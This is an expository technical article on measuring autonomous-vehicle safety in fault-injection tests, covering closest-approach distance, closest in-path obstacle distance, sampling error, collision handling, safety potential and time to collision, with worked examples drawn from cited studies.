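# Measuring the safety of autonomous vehicles under fault injection: closest-approach distance, lane deviation and fault-free golden runs

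## Fault injection in driving systems and why the vehicle's motion is measured

Fault injection tests a computer system by deliberately breaking part of it to see what happens. Engineers began doing this in the 1970s by shorting connections on circuit boards, and later found that they could inject faults with software instead. In a self-driving car, the system being tested is the driving system, which consists of the computers and programs that turn data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car it drives is called the ego vehicle. A tester corrupts a sensor reading, a program variable or a bit in a processor, lets the ego vehicle drive on, usually in a simulator, and checks whether anyone on the road would have been in danger.

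Most random faults have no visible effect. Others change a value inside the software without changing where the car goes. Testers therefore need to measure the car's motion. Two such measures are how close the car came to another road user and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study computer dependability distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which ordinary speech mixes up. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. The three form a chain because one component's failure is a fault for the next component that relies on it.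 For example, a perception program that outputs a wrong distance has failed, and that failure is an external fault for the planning program that receives the distance.

The driving literature uses the word "fault" more loosely. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the DriveFI tool, uses it for both injected faults and injected errors. Strictly, a tester who overwrites a distance variable injects an error directly, without a fault to cause it. The difference matters when comparing studies, because an error injected partway along the chain from fault to failure bypasses everything that might have stopped it earlier.

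Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault is brief. For example, a particle of cosmic radiation flips a bit in a processor register from 0 to 1, and the next write to that register replaces it. A persistent fault stays until something removes it. Some faults have a momentary cause but persist. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the stored weights (the learned numbers) of the neural network inside OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The weights stay fixed while the car drives, so every new camera frame passes through the same damaged network. They flipped two bits at a time because the usual error-correcting code for memory cannot repair a double flip.

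### From a flipped bit to the brakes

Suppose the ego vehicle is following a van, and a bit flips in a register of the graphics processor (GPU) that is computing the distance to the van. The flip may have no effect, because the program may never read that register again or may overwrite it first. This is an example of masking, in which a fault's effect disappears before it reaches the vehicle's behaviour.

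If the program does use the corrupted value, it may crash, hang and stop producing output, or finish normally with a wrong number that no check detects, which is called silent data corruption. A monitor can detect a crash or a hang and hand control to a backup, and Jha and colleagues expect the redundant systems in today's vehicles to recover from such events. Silent data corruption doesn't trigger this recovery, so the wrong number passes into later computations.

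Suppose a fault changes the measured distance to a van ahead from 40 m to 80 m. The perception software merges the camera's estimate with the lidar's, often with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that weighs each new measurement against a prediction from earlier ones. A single wrong value therefore moves the merged estimate only part of the way. Tracking software also keeps the van in the system's model of the road if it is missing from a single frame. If some of the error remains, the planner overestimates the gap and requests too little braking. A PID controller, a feedback rule that acts on the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, then smooths the request so that the command does not jump. The command goes over the car's internal network to the brakes only after all these steps.

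Production driving systems recompute their output 60 to 100 times a second, according to Jha and colleagues, so a new command replaces a wrong one within about 17 milliseconds. An unwanted acceleration of 3 m/s² held for that long adds roughly 0.05 m/s to the car's speed, which the system can correct by braking a moment later. If the road ahead is clear, the extra speed hardly matters.

A persistent fault removes much of this protection because the next computation repeats the mistake. A fault that enters late in the chain does too. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) compared bit flips in the perception, planning and control programs of one driving system. Flips in perception did the least damage and flips in control the most, which is consistent with there being almost nothing after the controller to absorb an error.

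### Where testers inject faults

Testers can enter this chain at three places: processor state, software variables and sensor data.

Injection into processor state comes closest to a real particle strike. Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019) built *Kayotee*, a tool that flips one or two bits in the result of a GPU instruction as it executes, and tried it on a proprietary Nvidia driving system. This method still somewhat overstates the danger of a random strike, because it always changes a value that the program has just produced, while many real strikes hit circuits whose contents are never read. Zhao and colleagues used a similar method, but flipped bits in network weights stored in memory rather than in registers.

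Kayotee can also overwrite the software variables that one program module passes to the next. It can replace a value with a random one, hold it at an extreme, scale it, or remove it, as when a detected obstacle drops off the list. This is much quicker than waiting for a random bit flip to produce the same error. The test shows how the car behaves if the obstacle vanishes, but not how often a hardware fault would make it vanish.

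Testers can inject sensor faults without access to the inside of the driving software, for example by adding noise to camera images or covering part of the view. Yuan and Kurdahi delay the time stamps on camera frames, so that frames arriving too late drop out, and shift a camera's recorded position and angle to imitate misalignment. Wherever they inject faults, testers group runs that share a fault type and a scenario into a campaign. A scenario is a scripted driving situation that the tester runs many times.

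### Closing the loop

The simplest test feeds recorded video to the driving system and checks whether the injected fault changes the output. In this open-loop test, the system's commands do not affect the recording. If the fault suppresses braking, the next frame still shows the van ahead at its recorded distance.

In closed-loop simulation, the driving system's commands move the ego vehicle. The simulator then updates the positions of all road users, generates the sensor data the ego vehicle would receive from its new position, and sends that data to the driving system. An error can grow in this loop, for example when a small steering mistake leaves the car at an angle from which the lane markings are harder to detect, or shrink when the system detects the drift and steers back. Zhao and colleagues argue that tests on isolated components or recorded data cannot faithfully capture these interactions.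 Closed-loop runs are harder to repeat, however, because small differences in timing affect the rest of the drive. Even fault-free runs of the same scenario differ, and Jha and colleagues had to add a synchronisation module to Kayotee to keep the variation within bounds.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the driving software on the real embedded hardware that would sit in the car and simulates only the world around it. In Yuan and Kurdahi's rig, a workstation runs CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and sends camera images ten times a second over Ethernet to an Nvidia Jetson board, which returns control commands 100 times a second. This setup includes the embedded computer's variations in timing and scheduling, which a simulation run entirely on a workstation leaves out. It is also slow, at an estimated 12 minutes per run including set-up, so a thousand runs take 200 hours.

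Test rigs for conventional vehicle electronics are set up the same way. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes a rig with a real control unit, a physical steering wheel and pedals, and a CAN bus, the standard network inside a car. The injector alters signals on the bus while the system runs. In *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation* (2026), the injector is likewise placed at the interface between the control unit and the simulator. The control unit's software is unchanged, so testers don't need access to its source code.

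### Why counting corrupted outputs is not enough

A traditional reliability experiment injects many faults and reports what share of them corrupted the output. For a driving system, that share depends heavily on which output the tester picks, and it doesn't measure the distance to the car in front. Jha and colleagues cite earlier studies of perception networks tested in isolation, in which up to 20% of faults caused silent data corruption. In their own GPU injections into a complete driving system, 1.9% corrupted the commands to the actuators, and none of those made the vehicle unsafe. The definition of silent data corruption also varies. In the Kayotee paper, Jha and colleagues apply the term to any run in which a monitored variable in the driving software changed, while the 1.9% includes only faults that corrupted the final commands.

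A count of corrupted bits can also understate the danger. Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of choosing two bits to flip. When they flipped random bits at a random moment, the ego vehicle broke the safe following distance in 0.5% of runs and left its lane in 1%, the same rate of lane departure as with no fault. They then searched for the bits that most distorted the network's predicted path, and flipped them when traffic or lane position left little margin. The vehicle then broke the safe following distance in 42.25% of runs and left its lane in 76%. Because the search looks for the worst cases, these figures do not estimate how often cosmic rays endanger a car. They do show that the number of corrupted bits barely predicts the outcome, which depended on the bits chosen and, to a lesser degree, on the moment.

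Testers record the motion of the ego vehicle and surrounding traffic, which a simulator can log at every time step. Closest-approach distance is the smallest gap between the ego vehicle and another road user during a run. A fault that delays braking can reduce this distance even when no collision follows.

Lane deviation is the ego vehicle's sideways distance from the centre of its lane. It detects steering faults even on an empty road, where there is no closest-approach distance to measure.

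Closest-approach distance and lane deviation both need a baseline, since a car in dense traffic passes close to others even when nothing is wrong. Testers get this baseline from golden runs, which are runs of the same scenario with no fault injected.

### From program traces to traffic violations

Golden runs were in use before self-driving cars. *A Software Profiling Methodology for Design and Assessment of Dependable Software* (Hiller, 2002) used them on the control software of an aircraft arresting system, which brings a landing aircraft to a stop. Hiller's tool logged chosen variables during a fault-free reference run and again during a run with an injected error, then compared the two logs sample by sample. The first mismatch in each variable showed when the error had reached it. The user could allow a margin for noisy signals. Any mismatch was useful because the aim was to trace how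 errors spread, so that designers would know where to put checks. The test is too strict for judging a car's safety, because a throttle value that differs by one per cent for an instant harms nobody.

*Beyond the golden run* lists golden runs, specifications and error-detection mechanisms as the prominent ways to judge the effect of a fault. It also shows that the golden-run approach fails for programs whose main control loop has an irregular period, a problem that could also affect sample-by-sample comparisons of two drives.

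The early injectors for driving turned from program variables to events on the road. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *AVFI*, a two-page paper for a 2018 workshop, described a fault injector for a neural network that drove a car in CARLA using one forward-facing camera. AVFI could inject four classes of fault: corrupted sensor or world data; hardware faults such as flipped or stuck bits; timing faults that delay, drop or reorder messages; and noise in the network's weights. It reported four metrics:

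- Mission success rate is the percentage of trips that the driving system completes within a fixed time.
- Traffic violations per kilometre counts lane violations, driving on the kerb and collisions.
- Accidents per kilometre counts the collisions alone.
- Time to traffic violation runs from the injection of a fault to the violation that it causes.

The results were preliminary. Faults in the camera input made both mission success and violations per kilometre more variable. Delaying the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or 2 seconds at the simulator's 15 frames a second, significantly increased the number of violations. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 m in 2 seconds.

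These metrics describe how the car drove, unlike a count of corrupted variables, but they include only events that took place. A run scores zero accidents whether the car missed a pedestrian by ten centimetres or ten metres, and a brief lane violation adds as much to the violation count as a collision. When violations are rare, a tester also needs many runs to tell two systems apart, whereas every run gives a usable distance measurement.

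Kayotee already monitored the gap to other vehicles and the position in the lane, but Jha and colleagues published no fault-injection results because Nvidia's system was proprietary. The DriveFI experiments of the same year reported both distances and compared them with fault-free golden runs. Mission success is still used as a measure, however. Yuan and Kurdahi use the clearance between vehicles to check that a generated test has a real effect, then report their results as mission success rates. On their hardware rig, losing 10% of camera frames cut the success rate to 54.58% for overtaking but only to 94.16% for following another vehicle. The success rate does not measure how close the car came to the one ahead in the successful runs.

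## Closest-approach distance

The closest-approach distance of a run is the smallest gap, at any moment, between the outline of the ego vehicle and the outline of any other road user. As a formula,

$$D = \min_{t_0 \le t \le t_1}\ \min_{i}\ d\big(E(t), O_i(t)\big)$$

where $E(t)$ is the patch of road that the ego vehicle covers at time $t$, $O_i(t)$ is the patch that road user $i$ covers, and $d$ is the straight-line distance between the two nearest points of those patches. The measurement runs from $t_0$ to $t_1$. In a fault-injection run it makes sense to start at the moment of injection, because nothing earlier can be an effect of the fault. The golden runs then need the same starting point.

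Simulators usually represent a vehicle's outline by a bounding box, which is a rectangle when seen from above. *ReGentS* (2024), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, computes $d$ between these boxes at every time step and counts a collision if $d$ is ever zero or less. The rectangle includes corners that a real bumper rounds off, so it slightly understates diagonal gaps. A box drawn without mirrors overstates the gap to a cyclist alongside, by about 10 cm for a Tesla Model Y, which is 1.920 m wide without mirrors and 2.129 m with them according to Tesla's *Dimensions*.

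The minimum is one way to reduce a changing distance to a single number. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of safety measures, also lists the maximum, the mean, quantiles and sums, and finds no general argument for any of them. *SafePlanner* (2026), a tool that searches for bugs in planning software, uses the average distance to another vehicle. An average can almost completely hide a short event. For example, a car that spends 59 seconds 20 m behind a van and one second touching it has an average gap of 19.7 m.

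The review also describes the "distance of closest encounter", which is the smallest future distance between two road users, as predicted by a motion model at one instant. It is easy to confuse with closest-approach distance, which is the smallest distance that actually occurred.

### Outlines, centres and axles

Minimum distance is one of the two most common safety measures in simulation testing, according to *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021). Testers usually measure it between the objects' centres or between their closest surfaces, and the choice can change the value by several metres.

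The Model Y is 4.794 m long, so if two of them stand nose to tail with 0.5 m between the bumpers, their centres are 5.29 m apart. If they drive side by side in lanes 3.5 m wide, their centres are 3.5 m apart and there is 1.58 m between the doors. Centre distance therefore ranks ordinary driving in adjacent lanes as a closer approach than stopping half a metre from a bumper, even though the gap between the cars is larger. Subtracting half of each car's length from the centre distance gives the correct gap for the nose-to-tail cars, but it gives −1.29 m for the side-by-side cars, which wrongly indicates a collision.

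*Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) treats each vehicle as a single point and notes that a more precise version would include size and shape. Under this simplification, two cars collide only when their points coincide. But two Model Ys in the same lane with their centres 2 m apart would overlap by 2.79 m.

Tools differ in which point they use as a car's position. OpenSCENARIO, a file format for test scenarios from the standards body ASAM, places a vehicle's reference point on the ground below the centre of the rear axle, as ASAM's *6.3 Coordinate systems* specifies. For a Model Y, that point is 3.783 m behind the front bumper and 1.011 m ahead of the rear one. Ignoring the pedestrian's depth, a pedestrian standing 1 m in front of the car is therefore 4.78 m from the reference point, while one standing 1 m behind the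 car is 2.01 m from it.

Another ASAM standard, OSI, uses the centre of the bounding box instead. ASAM's *Offer possibility to also use the center of the bounding box* is a feature request to harmonise the two. The choice of reference point doesn't affect the measured distance between identical cars following each other on a straight road. But when two Model Ys face each other with 1 m between their front bumpers, their box centres are 5.79 m apart and their rear axles are 8.57 m apart.

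OpenSCENARIO can measure the gap between two road users' outlines. In ASAM's *6.4 Distances*, setting the freeSpace attribute to "true" gives the distance between the nearest points of their bounding boxes, or zero if the boxes intersect, while "false" gives the distance between their reference points. Not every tool supports this attribute. *OpenSCENARIO Support*, the documentation for ScenarioRunner, which runs such scenarios in CARLA, lists it as unsupported for distance conditions. It is safer to log every road user's position, heading and box size and compute the gap afterwards.

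### The closest obstacle in the path

A driver following a van mostly cares about the gap measured along the lane. On a straight road this equals the gap between the bumpers, but on a bend it is longer than the straight-line distance. For example, a van a quarter of a turn ahead on a curve of 20 m radius is 31.4 m away along the lane and 28.3 m in a straight line. At a junction where the road continues in several directions, ASAM leaves the distance along the road undefined unless a chosen route removes the ambiguity.

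Distance along the lane does not include sideways separation, so a car level with the ego vehicle in the next lane is at distance zero. The measure is useful only for objects in the ego vehicle's own path. Jha and colleagues restricted it to such objects in the DriveFI experiments, calculating the distance to the closest in-path obstacle (CIPO) in every scene, or camera frame. The smallest of these distances in a run is min-CIPO.

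Without this restriction, a car in another lane can mask the effect of a fault. Suppose that in every run the ego vehicle overtakes a slower car in the next lane, passing 1.58 m from it. The closest-approach distance can never exceed 1.58 m, with or without a fault. If a fault shrinks the smallest gap to a van ahead from 16 m to 5 m, the closest-approach distance stays the same, while min-CIPO falls by 11 m.

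The drawback of min-CIPO is that it excludes vehicles behind and beside the ego vehicle, and crossing traffic until it enters the path. This mattered little in DriveFI's scenarios, where the ego vehicle never changed lanes and no vehicle trailed it, but it can matter a great deal in other traffic.

In *SUFI*, Maleki and Sangchoolie (2021) injected faults into driver-assistance models in the traffic simulator SUMO. Ten vehicles drove on a three-lane road with a speed limit of 36 m/s. The ego vehicle was stuck behind a slower one, and another vehicle, the follower, occupied the lane to its left. In the golden run, the ego vehicle stayed in its lane. One group of faults corrupted the parameter that sets how readily the ego vehicle changes lanes. SUMO divides the gap it requires in the target lane by this parameter, whose normal value is 1. At the largest value injected, 1,000, a required gap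 of 30 m shrinks to 3 cm.

When the parameter stuck at a random value for the rest of the run, at least one vehicle braked harder than 5 m/s² in 1,296 of 2,000 runs. In each of those runs, the follower braked hardest. Maleki and Sangchoolie classified runs by braking, not distance, but the lane change likely affected min-CIPO too. The ego vehicle left the slower vehicle's path, so the road ahead of it probably cleared just as the follower had to brake.

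Other faults affected different vehicles. When Maleki and Sangchoolie lengthened the ego vehicle's reaction time, the ego vehicle braked hardest in 94.6% of the cases with notable braking. In the other 5.4%, a vehicle other than the ego vehicle or the follower braked hardest. They conclude that testers should take all surrounding traffic into account.

Closest-approach distance does this only partly. It includes the follower's distance to the ego vehicle, but not its distance to other cars. If the follower brakes and a third car runs into it, the closest-approach distance doesn't change. Detecting that collision requires measuring the gap between every pair of vehicles, which for ten vehicles means 45 pairs instead of nine.

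### Sampling error

A simulator logs positions at separate moments, and the true minimum distance usually falls between two of them. In DriveFI, new sensor data arrived 7.5 times a second, or once every 0.133 s. Jha and colleagues counted a gap below 1.0 m as a hazard, but at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap changes by 1.33 m between samples.

The effect of sampling error on the closest-approach distance depends on the kind of encounter. When the ego vehicle brakes behind a van, the gap is smallest when the two speeds are equal, and it hardly changes around that moment. The nearest sample is at most 0.067 s from the minimum, so if the ego vehicle is slowing 6 m/s² faster than the van, the sampled distance exceeds the smallest gap by at most ½ × 6 × 0.067², or about 1.3 cm.

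In a crossing encounter the error is larger. Suppose a cyclist passes the ego vehicle's front corner at a relative speed of 10 m/s, with 0.5 m between them at the closest point. If one sample falls 0.067 s before that point and the next 0.067 s after it, both show a gap of 0.83 m. In general, when samples fall on both sides of the minimum, the error is at most half the distance covered between samples, a limit of 0.67 m here.

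The full 1.33 m error can occur when the recording stops. A car 1.30 m from a van and closing at 10 m/s hits it 0.13 s later, just before the next sample is due. If the simulator ends the run on impact, the smallest gap in the log is 1.30 m, so the run passes the 1.0 m test even though it ended in a collision. Min-CIPO can have the same error when an obstacle leaves the path between two samples.

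Sampling also makes some published values ambiguous. Jha and colleagues describe all runs below their 1.0 m threshold as collisions, yet the median min-CIPO in the campaign that produced most of these runs was 0.32 m rather than zero. At 7.5 samples a second, a recorded gap of 0.32 m could be either a collision between samples or a near miss.

The simplest remedy is to sample more often. Zhao and colleagues ran their simulations in steps of about 10 ms, in which a gap closing at 10 m/s changes by only 0.10 m. If the log is already fixed, a tester can estimate the minimum between samples from the relative position $\mathbf{p}$ and relative velocity $\mathbf{v}$ of the two road users. *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (2026) gives the standard formulas for the time until the closest point and the distance there:

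$$t^* = -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}, \qquad d^* = \frac{|\mathbf{v}\times\mathbf{p}|}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

If $t^*$ lies between zero and the sampling interval, the closest approach fell between that sample and the next. For the cyclist, the formulas correctly give a minimum distance of 0.5 m, 0.067 s after the sample. They assume two points moving at constant velocity. For vehicles modelled as rectangles, a tester can interpolate both vehicles' positions and headings between samples and recompute the gap between their outlines at these finer time steps.

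### Empty roads, queues and collisions

In one of DriveFI's urban scenarios, all the other vehicles were in another lane, so none was ahead of the ego vehicle or behind it. With nothing in the path, min-CIPO has no value. Recording zero would indicate a collision, and recording the sensor's maximum range would indicate an obstacle at that distance. Infinity is better, and *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* uses it for time to collision when two predicted paths never meet. A few infinite values make the mean infinite but usually leave the median finite. Testers should also report how many runs had no obstacle in the path, because a fault that steers the car out of its lane can also leave the path empty.

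A queue causes the opposite problem, because a car that rolls to a stop 0.9 m behind a van at a red light falls below a 1.0 m limit without having done anything dangerous. Distance alone doesn't distinguish this from coming within 0.9 m of the van at motorway speed, which is the main reason for measures that take speed into account. The queue can also hide an earlier event. If every run of a scenario ends with a stop 0.9 m behind the van, a fault that brought the car within 3 m of a cyclist 30 seconds earlier doesn't change the minimum. Splitting the run into phases, or keeping a separate minimum for each road user, prevents this.

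Collisions need a rule of their own. With outlines, every collision has a closest-approach distance of zero, whether the car nudged a bumper at 1 m/s or struck it at 15 m/s. At equal mass, the second impact carries 225 times the kinetic energy. There are several ways to separate them:

- Javanmardi and colleagues replace the distance with a speed. A run without a collision scores minus its minimum distance, so a 2 m miss scores −2 and a 0.1 m miss scores −0.1. A collision scores plus half the relative speed at impact, so 1 m/s gives 0.5 and 15 m/s gives 7.5. This ranks runs sensibly for a search algorithm, but an average of the scores would mix metres with metres per second.
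- *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), a competition for simulated traffic, uses a signed distance that becomes negative when two boxes overlap. Collisions then have different values, but the depth of the overlap depends partly on the time step and on how the simulator handles contact. It is a poor guide to severity.
- Some of the studies in the 2021 survey of simulation testing approximate severity by the ego vehicle's own speed at impact. That gives zero for a stationary ego vehicle that another car hits from behind, so relative speed is the safer choice.

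When a fault-injection run involves a collision, it seems best to leave the distance at zero and record the impact speed in a separate column. The zero should be taken from the simulator's collision log, since distance samples can miss the moment of contact.

Ending a run early also affects runs without a collision. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), which compared eight driving models in closed-loop simulation, stopped measuring at the first collision, at the first departure from the road, or when the car was at least 4 m from the recorded human path. If a car left the road after ten seconds, its closest-approach distance may look safe only because the car had just ten seconds to come close to anyone.

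### When a larger distance is not safer

Suppose a fault holds the brake at its maximum and the ego vehicle stops in its lane, 40 m short of a van that it would normally have followed at 16 m. Its min-CIPO is more than twice as good as without the fault, but any danger now comes from behind. Closest-approach distance, which isn't restricted to objects ahead, would register a following car that stopped just short of the ego vehicle. If the road behind were empty, the fault would look like an improvement even by this measure.

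A driving system can keep a larger average gap from other road users and still collide more often. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* measured the smallest gap between the outline of the ego vehicle and that of any other road user in 913 scenes. It labels this distance diagnostic, with "no preferred direction". The model with the smallest average gap, 3.64 m, got furthest along its route and had front or side collisions in 10.5% of scenes. The model with the largest, 4.65 m, had such collisions in 15.6% of scenes and was far more often in a lane meant for oncoming traffic.

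These figures compare different systems with different driving styles. A fault-injection campaign compares one system with itself, so a drop in distance is more likely to mean trouble. But a rise doesn't show that the fault was harmless. Testers should check for changes in both directions and record how far the car got along its route.

### What to record beside the minimum

The tester can resolve many of these ambiguities by storing a few more values from the moment of closest approach. The table gives five invented runs.

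| Run | Closest approach | Other road user | Ego vehicle's speed | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in a queue | 0.9 m | Van ahead | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Hard braking on a motorway | 0.9 m | Van ahead | 25 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Cyclist crosses in front | 0.9 m | Cyclist, front right | 8 m/s | 9.4 m/s |
| Nudge in a queue | 0 m | Van ahead | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Collision on a motorway | 0 m | Van ahead | 25 m/s | 15 m/s |

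Relative speed alone doesn't distinguish the first two runs, because when one vehicle follows another without hitting it, their speeds are equal at the closest point, even if the approach was dangerous. The ego vehicle's own speed does distinguish them, as would the highest closing speed in the preceding seconds. In a collision, the relative speed is the impact speed, and the tester must measure it just before contact because the simulated crash changes both vehicles' speeds.

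The time of the minimum is also worth recording, because a minimum two seconds after the injection is easier to attribute to the fault than one forty seconds later. Javanmardi and colleagues record this time and the angles between the vehicles at that moment, which distinguish a rear-end approach from a crossing one.

### True and perceived positions

All of these values depend on where the positions come from. A simulator stores the true position of every road user, while the driving system has only its own estimate, which a fault may have corrupted. In the DriveFI paper, Jha and colleagues say that the driving system's perception layer calculates the distance to the closest in-path obstacle. They also calculate the paper's safety potential from a distance that they assume comes directly from the car's sensors. Yet several of their campaigns corrupted this information by deleting an obstacle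 or changing its distance.

Suppose a van is 12 m ahead, the next vehicle is 60 m ahead, and a fault deletes the van from the driving system's list of obstacles. The closest obstacle on the list is now 60 m away, so the ego vehicle speeds up and hits the van. The smallest distance in the perception log may still be 12 m, while the true minimum is zero. A fault can also make the logged distance too small. If it creates a phantom obstacle half a metre ahead, the log shows a near-collision on an empty road.

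The distance used to judge safety therefore has to come from the simulator's true positions. Zhao and colleagues took their ground-truth record of collisions and lane departures from the simulation platform. The perceived distance is still worth logging at every time step because the planner used it. If the two distances diverge before the car brakes too late, the fault acted through perception. If they agree throughout and the car still brakes too late, the error entered in planning or control.

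## Distance margins that take speed into account

Judged by distance alone, a car stopped 1 m behind a van in a queue looks less safe than a car 8 m behind the same van and closing at 20 m/s. The stopped car is in no danger while it and the van stay put, but the moving car will hit the van in 0.4 seconds at that speed. To avoid the collision by braking alone, it would have to slow at 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m/s², about twice the 12 m/s² that Intel's *Parameter Discussion* gives as the upper limit for modern cars.

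Several measures correct this by combining the gap with speed. They differ mainly in whether they assume the vehicle ahead will stand still, keep its speed or brake hard. To compare them, suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road, 30 m behind a van doing 15 m/s. Unless stated otherwise, the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and the van can brake at 8 m/s², values Intel takes from a rule of thumb in German driving schools.

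### Stopping distance

In the Kayotee paper, Jha and colleagues split the stopping distance into three parts:

$$D_s = D_p + D_r + D_b$$

The perception distance $D_p$ is how far the car travels before its driver, human or computer, recognises a hazard. The reaction distance $D_r$ is how far it travels between recognition and the start of braking, and the braking distance $D_b$ is how far it travels while braking.

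Jha and colleagues take the computer's worst-case perception time to be one camera frame. At DriveFI's 7.5 frames a second, a frame lasts 0.133 s, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 2.7 m. They give no figure for the computer's reaction time, but 0.1 s would add 2 m. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m, so the total stopping distance is 54.7 m. An alert human would need 100 to 105 m, using Jha and colleagues' figures of 1.75 s for perception and 0.75 to 1 s for reaction.

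One frame is the worst case only if the system recognises the van in the first frame that shows it. A fault that hides the van for ten more frames adds 26.7 m.

The largest part of the total depends on the assumed deceleration, so a stopping distance means little unless that deceleration is stated. Jha and colleagues calculate braking distance from speed alone and quote a minimum of 64 m from 55 mph, which implies about 4.7 m/s². At 8 m/s² the ego vehicle in the example would need 25 m instead of 50 m, and on ice it would need far more than 50 m.

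Kayotee compares the stopping distance with the collision distance, which is how far the ego vehicle would travel before the predicted collision. If both vehicles keep their speeds, the ego vehicle catches the van after travelling 120 m in 6 s, so it has plenty of room to stop. Jha and colleagues point out that two cars on a highway may be only 20 m apart while the collision distance is much longer.

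### Safety potential

The DriveFI paper turns this comparison into a single number. Jha and colleagues define the safety potential as

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

and call the car safe when $\delta$ is above zero both along and across its direction of travel. Here $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the distance the car needs to stop at its maximum comfortable deceleration. It leaves out perception and reaction, so in the example it is 50 m. The lane boundaries count as objects, which means that drifting out of the lane makes the sideways safety potential negative even on an empty road.

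The difficulty is $d_{\text{safe}}$. The paper first defines it as the maximum distance the car can travel without colliding, and later as the current distance to the closest object in its path. These agree for a parked van but not for a moving one:

| Assumption about the van | $d_{\text{safe}}$ | Safety potential |
|---|---|---|
| It is treated as standing still | 30 m | −20 m |
| It brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 14.1 m | 44.1 m | −5.9 m |
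| It keeps its speed, as does the ego vehicle | 120 m | +70 m |

So the same situation counts as dangerous or comfortable depending on a choice that the formula doesn't show. Anyone reusing the measure has to state which version of $d_{\text{safe}}$ they calculated.

The safety potential is good at showing how much error a situation can absorb. In one of the paper's examples, the ego vehicle is travelling at 33.5 m/s when another car moves into its lane, cutting the safety potential from 20 m to 2 m. If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², an extra 2.3 m/s of speed would use up the original 20 m, but an extra 0.24 m/s is enough after the lane change. DriveFI injects its throttle fault at that point, and a collision follows.

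*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* describes a measure that is also called "safety potential" but differs from DriveFI's. It comes from the Safety Force Field framework and compares the time each vehicle needs to stop with the time until their paths intersect. A positive value can indicate danger in that framework, whereas it indicates safety in DriveFI.

### Deriving the emergency stop

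On a straight road, $d_{\text{stop}}$ is simply $v_0^2/(2a_{\max})$. DriveFI also needs it for a car that is turning, and starts from three equations of motion:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{v\tan\phi}{L}$$

The car is at $(x, y)$ with speed $v$ and heading $\theta$. Its front wheels are turned by the angle $\phi$, and $L$ is the distance between its axles. In an emergency stop, the car brakes at $a_{\max}$ and holds its steering angle at $\phi_0$.

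Its speed then falls steadily, $v = v_0 - a_{\max}t$, and reaches zero at $t_{\text{stop}} = v_0/a_{\max}$. The length of the path is the area under this line:

$$s = \frac{v_0^2}{2a_{\max}}$$

Dividing the heading equation by the speed gives the change in heading per metre travelled, $\kappa = \tan\phi_0/L$. This is constant, so the car follows a circular arc of radius $1/\kappa$ however hard it brakes. Adding up the forward and sideways movement along the arc gives the stopping position:

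$$\Delta x = \frac{\sin(\theta_0+\kappa s)-\sin\theta_0}{\kappa}, \qquad \Delta y = \frac{\cos\theta_0-\cos(\theta_0+\kappa s)}{\kappa}$$

With the wheels straight, these become $s\cos\theta_0$ and $s\sin\theta_0$. Jha and colleagues integrate numerically, which arbitrary braking and steering would require, but this manoeuvre has an exact solution.

They also print equations for the car's acceleration, which contain an error. Differentiating the equations of motion gives

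$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -a_{\max}\cos\theta - v\sin\theta\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}, \qquad \frac{d^2y}{dt^2} = -a_{\max}\sin\theta + v\cos\theta\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

where the first term in each comes from braking and the second from turning. The printed versions instead multiply $a_{\max}$ by the rate of turning, which gives units of m/s³ rather than m/s². With them, a car going straight would never slow down, so this is more likely a misprint than a fault in the software.

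Suppose the ego vehicle has a wheelbase of 2.9 m and its front wheels are turned by 0.83°, so it follows an arc of 200 m radius. Braking from 20 m/s, it stops 49.5 m ahead and 6.2 m to the side. That is well outside its lane on a straight road, but the same steering would keep it in the centre of the lane on a bend of 200 m radius. The sideways comparison therefore makes sense only if the tester measures movement relative to the lane. The model leaves out skidding, slopes and banked roads, so it can underestimate the stopping distance on a wet descent.

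### Time to collision

Time to collision is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and course. *HERMES* (2026), a study of traffic conflicts at junctions, traces it to work by Hayward in 1972. For one vehicle following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_e - v_f} = \frac{30}{20-15} = 6\ \text{s}$$

where $v_e$ is the ego vehicle's speed and $v_f$ the speed of the vehicle in front.

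Time to collision is undefined when the gap isn't closing, as with two cars 1 m apart that are both travelling at 30 m/s, although even slight braking by the front car would cause a crash. Recording the value as infinity, which is convenient in a program, gives this pair the same score as an empty road.

Some studies give formulas that don't distinguish closing gaps from opening ones. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) divides the distance by the absolute difference in speed, which would give 6 s even if the van were pulling away at 5 m/s. The study took its values from SUMO's built-in calculation, so the formula may not have affected its results, but anyone who copies the formula will count harmless situations as conflicts.

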